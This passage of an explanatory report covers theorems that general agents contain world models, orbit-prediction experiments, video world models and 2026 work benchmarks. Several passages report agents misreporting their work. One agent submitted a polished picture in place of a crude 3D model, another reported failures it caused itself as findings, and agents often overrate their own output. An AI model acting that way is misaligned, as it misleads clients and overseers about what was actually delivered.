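When $r$ is 2, green succeeds 38% of the time and blue 62%. When $r$ is 3, green succeeds 65% of the time. A perfect agent therefore switches from blue to green when $r$ reaches 3, which it would do only if the true probability were between about 26% and 35%. With 1,000 restarts instead of ten, the observer could narrow the probability to a range about a tenth of a percentage point wide. The observer can repeat this for every state, action and outcome.

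An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, because near the switching point both buttons are almost equally good. Richens and colleagues prove that, for an agent that can achieve goals of depth $n$, the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With a true probability of 30% and a failure rate of 10%, this limit is 22 percentage points for goals of depth 11. The recovered figure could be anywhere from 8% to 52%, a range too wide to be much of a model. At depth 1,001, the limit falls to 2.2 points. Even for an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the limit at that depth would be 6.5 points. Recovering the probability of a rare event with useful accuracy takes even longer goals. If 1% of restarts damage the motor, the limit at depth 11 is 4.7 points, so an agent could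 perform as the theorem requires without having learned that the damage ever happens.

An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need such a model. If its goal is to clear the jam with its next action, it only has to know that restarting works more often than reversing the belt. It would restart whether the chances of success were 30% and 20% or 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful limit on the transition probabilities can be worked out from such an agent's choices, even if it is optimal.

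They also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's main assumption. The environment had 20 states and five actions, and the agents learned from recordings of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula. This suggests that even an agent that does well only on most goals needs a reasonable model, though the test environment had far fewer states than a factory.

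### Knowledge without a separate model

These theorems are about information, so they don't determine how an agent stores what it knows. In principle, an engineer could build an agent as a giant table listing the right action for every goal and every history. No part of the table would look like a model, but an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its entries. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In practice, the table would be too large to build, and learning how the environment works might take less of a network's limited capacity than memorizing the right actions.

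The theorems therefore don't support any particular design. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) observes that researchers use "world model" loosely, for anything from a predictor of dynamics to a learned simulator. Zhu also argues that one system can both predict and choose actions without a separate model for each.

The second theorem also guarantees less about causes than the first. Suppose each state of the factory includes the speed of the line and the heat of the motor. An agent can learn how likely every combination is after each of its actions, and plan perfectly for any goal, without knowing whether speed causes heat or heat causes speed. If someone then fits a fan, the agent may not be able to tell whether the jams will stop. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new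 goals in the same one.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of either proof, and later work has mostly relaxed their assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the second theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. Cifuentes proves that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly, although the guarantee is weaker. For an agent that randomises, with the same 30% probability and 10% failure rate, the limit is 57 percentage points at depth 11 and 2.9 at depth 1,001. Cifuentes also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough, namely those with only two alternatives.

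Another extension connects world models with memory. In both original theorems, the agent knows which goal or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption. The agent then has only its own history to go on, so any information about which world it is in must be in its memory. The technician is usually in this position, because nobody tells her when a guide rail has worked loose. The same paper reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the first theorem in 2025 to a series of decisions that affect the environment, which covers much more of her work than a single choice about standby.

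In some settings, current agents still perform far below the level the theorems assume. The models that tried ACED-Repair almost never fixed faults with two causes, so the first theorem doesn't guarantee that they understood the systems they were repairing. They might have had good causal models and used them badly. People don't meet the assumptions exactly either. The technician couldn't judge whether 300 or 301 restarts out of 1,000 were likely to work, and she would make poor decisions after some changes to the factory. The proofs support the conclusion that an agent needs a more accurate model to perform better on more goals and after more changes.

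### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

An accurate predictor can still miss the law behind what it predicts. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and the same law applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would go from predicting orbits to learning Newton's law.

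Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true values for our own solar system. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed very little further training, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

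Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. The true force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close. In one formula, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19 m_1))$ and didn't depend on distance. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was possible.

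Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn only what they need to predict the next move. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. MuZero's hidden state can similarly leave out anything that doesn't affect its play.

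They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the path of a planet and ten of its 450 force values, without saying the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models must have read about Newton's law many times. This was a small test of models from 2025, and it mainly measured whether they recognised that the law was relevant.

The orbit experiment doesn't contradict the theorems. The network had one task, pursued no goals and never had to cope with an intervention, so neither theorem guarantees that it would learn anything about gravity. But the result shows how modest the second theorem's conclusion is. Richens and colleagues count any accurate approximation of what happens next as a world model, and by that standard the orbit network came close to having one. A machine would need more than that to work out the path of a spacecraft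 after it fires its engine.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the problem was how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. An untrained network doesn't know which intervals are close together, and this one never learned their positions precisely. Without accurate distances, it couldn't calculate the force. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates and added some noise during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

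The network switched from ellipses to forces only when the researchers reduced its context to the last two positions. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, and Newton's law then determines the next position. The force could be read from the network's internal numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.999 when the context was two positions, compared with about 0.9 when it was 100. For the measurements of the ellipse, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100.

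Yet the network with the longer context made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. They suspect, but didn't directly test, that only a network that had found the underlying mechanism could handle cases very different from its training data. They also used their knowledge of Newton's law to choose the context length, and simplified the problem by giving every star the same mass.

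### LeCun's case for learning from video

Yann LeCun wants machines to learn their world models largely from video. Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build designs like his, because an agent that must learn a world model anyway may as well learn it directly. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but the theorem applies equally to a language model that becomes capable enough by other means. GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't use LeCun's architecture, wrote symbolic notes on unfamiliar games that were a kind of world model.

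LeCun's argument is more about what is practical to learn. A video of the bottling line includes reflections on the glass and drops of water on the belt, which nobody could predict in detail and which rarely affect whether the line jams. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on them. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compact description of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels.

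*Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes how the video version, V-JEPA, works. The training program hides parts of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into a list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for the hidden parts. A third network, the predictor, learns to predict the second list from the first. The encoders could make prediction easy but useless by giving every video the same numbers. Treating the two encoders differently reduces this risk.

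V-JEPA 2 (2025) has 1.2 billion weights and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it correctly identified the type of movement in 77.3% of clips on one test. On a harder test, where it had to predict what a person in a kitchen would do next, it scored 39.7% even with five guesses each time.

Most of this video has the same limitation as the technician's log, because the model watches events without choosing any of them. Researchers therefore trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of robot recordings to take the robot's actions into account. The robot receives a picture of the desired result and searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a description similar to the picture's. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that this worked on a robot arm that had contributed no training data, without rewards or practice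 on the task. This is good evidence of transfer, but moving objects to match a picture takes far fewer steps than the goals for which the second theorem guarantees an accurate model.

The original predictor also gives only one future, whereas a planner often needs to know how likely each of several futures is. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version that represents this uncertainty, but so far only theory and toy experiments support it.

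*RoboJEPA* (October 2026) kept V-JEPA's encoder fixed and trained the predictor on a much larger mixture of demonstrations from different kinds of robot, to study how performance changes with more data and a bigger network. Its training data differ so much from V-JEPA 2's that the results aren't directly comparable. Keeping the encoder fixed saves computation but limits the predictor to the details that the encoder already preserves. If the encoder doesn't preserve the fact that a guide rail is slightly loose, more robot data won't help the predictor predict the jam that the rail will cause.

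## Paid projects and easy questions as tests of all the abilities together

A system with every prerequisite of general intelligence should be able to do whole jobs and should rarely fail at things most people find easy. In November 2026, the best AI model matched a paid professional on 41% of a set of freelance projects. The five best models on a set of easy questions were right at least 96% of the time on a single try, but much less often when they had to be right consistently. In the same month, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a system can do exceptional work in one field and still be unreliable at ordinary work.

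### Freelance projects with a professional's answer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that people had already completed. Most came from freelancers on the website Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of past work along with the client's instructions and files. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects covered 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis.

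In one project, a client wants a new design for an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The agent gets a photo and a table of measurements, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold. A human judge compares the agent's files with the professional's and gives one of three grades:

1. A reasonable client wouldn't accept the agent's work.
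2. The client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's.
3. The client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's.

The automation rate is the share of projects with a grade of 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly every project. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence that judges would agree about a model that passes 41% of projects.

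The index leaves out physical work, work that involves dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. The bottling technician's job would be excluded for all three reasons.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

In October 2025, the best agent automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. According to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, most successes were creative projects such as logos and sound effects, along with some reports. The agents could make something new from a simple prompt but failed at complex editing and at instructions with many precise steps.

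The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Part of the rise may be due to a better harness. The newer agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would. The testers added the second agent because agents tended to overrate their own work.

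In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could easily move these scores by 5 or 6 points, but it can't explain a gap of 20 points.

Scores like these are comparable only if people do the judging. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, for which its average was about right. But the automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

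### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI, which also ran the board game test, tried models on work that its employees do. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models did 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

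Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of Epoch AI's requirements. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have needed revision if a person had submitted it. An editor would still have to find out which requirements each report didn't meet.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task either. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

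In the research tasks, the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. An employee with that last habit would be hard to train, because someone who can't see that a colleague's report is better has no reason to change their own.

Models do worse on this test than they would on a fixed list of tasks, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped basic charts after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and it now partly automates that work. Models also get only one attempt, so the test doesn't measure whether they would improve with feedback. A new designer would get comments on a bad chart and probably do better the next time.

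### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions. For example, models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

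The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%, as Faisal reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026). Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes random errors will get four questions in a row right only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time.

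Kelly and colleagues also calculated a lenient score, which gives credit if any of several tries succeeds, and the top five models all reached 100%. This suggests that they have the necessary abilities but apply them inconsistently, though a model could also succeed by guessing. If it couldn't make out the steam and chose at random between three, four and five mugs, it would be right at least once in four tries about 80% of the time.

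Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text, probably because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model missed in the picture. Vision was also one of GPT-5's weak points on the ten-ability test.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions for "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in such a capable model. They required only that most people could answer the questions, so a person who answered each one several times might make occasional mistakes too.

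### How small errors add up

An error rate of 1% sounds harmless, but it can ruin a long task. If a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and any error spoils the result, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

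The same arithmetic could explain the rapid progress on freelance projects. If every project had 100 steps, an agent would need to get 96.4% of steps right to complete 2.5% of projects, and 99.1% to complete 41.3%. Agents could therefore have improved that much by making a quarter as many mistakes, without acquiring any new ability.

But the Center for AI Safety found that the mid-2026 models did about as well on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones. The formula predicts that a model that completes 16% of ten-hour projects would complete only about 2.5% of projects with twice as many steps. The hours a person needs are apparently a poor guide to how many chances a model has to go wrong. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

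Agents can also correct their mistakes, and the formula doesn't include this. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and then finds and fixes 90% of its errors. Its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, so its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Agents' tendency to overrate their own work therefore matters a lot, because an agent that can't see what is wrong with a deliverable gets no benefit from another 20 hours to improve it.

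### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI described the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some that are easy to find, have a real part of exactly 1/2. It implies that the number of primes up to $x$ never differs from a standard estimate by much more than $\sqrt{x}\ln x$.

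The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Without a checker, even one random error per million lines would leave only about a one in 24 million chance that the whole proof was right. A checker rejects faulty lines, and the model can try again. If only one attempt in ten were correct, the model would need about ten times as many attempts, but the finished proof would be just as reliable. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

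Lean therefore provided the reliability that models lack when they count coffee mugs. A proof also requires no eyesight or sense of what a client would like. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of intelligence to an engine doesn't fit mathematics, where a model's weak vision didn't prevent a historic result. Claude also had help from Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

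The contrast also exists within a single model. Anthropic reports that the Fable and Mythos 5.2 model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check in 30 hours. The same model did worse than the professional on almost 59% of the freelance projects.

### Work that a computer can check

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell good answers from bad. A proof checker can do this millions of times with little compute, but no program can reliably judge whether a chart is clear. In Epoch AI's October results, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement, which fits this explanation.

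The gap exists, but it isn't clear that it is growing. Freelance projects are hard to check automatically, as the failed automated judge shows, yet the best score on them rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. Progress in mathematics may have been faster still, but there is no common scale for comparing the two.

Agents can also fail at tasks whose results can be checked. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method for AI models that matched one from a recent paper they had never seen. Improvements in performance were measurable, yet the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gains after thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Perhaps the agents couldn't do enough trial and error, since each experiment takes far longer than checking a line of Lean. They may also have been poor at choosing which ideas to try.

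A model can also lead in one field but not in another, even when both have automatic tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on an index of mathematics benchmarks but scored below Fable 5.1 on a similar index for software.

### Tracing a failure to a missing ability

A failed project often doesn't show which ability was missing. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This looks like a failure of causal inference, because Astra should have raised the limit and rerun the experiment to check whether the limit had caused the failures.

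Yet Astra had identified every cause correctly in one group of tests on *Causal Discovery Bench*, where the whole task was to find causes. It seems to have had the ability but not used it when nobody asked about causes.

Fable 5.1's graphic design is harder to interpret. Epoch AI gave the model many examples of the house style, but it still produced a chart with too much information. It may have failed to see the clutter, to work out the style from the examples, or to understand what a reader needs. A tester could help distinguish between these explanations by asking the model to choose between its own chart and the human designer's without saying which was which. If it chose the designer's, poor perception would be an unlikely explanation. In the November round, models tended to prefer their own work, which suggests that the problem is at least partly poor judgement.

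Fable 5's ring looked good at first, but it had simple rounded prongs that a jeweller would consider low-effort. Here too, the model may have lacked knowledge of how professionals shape prongs, or it may have had that knowledge but been unable to make such prongs with the software.

Lacking some abilities would hardly lower a model's scores on these tests. Only two of the 136 families in *Humanity's First Exam* are about causes and counterfactuals, so a model could fail both and still score above 98%. Lasting memory matters even less. Kelly and colleagues' questions each take a single turn, and the freelance projects and office tasks are separate assignments, so a model doesn't need to remember one when it starts the next.
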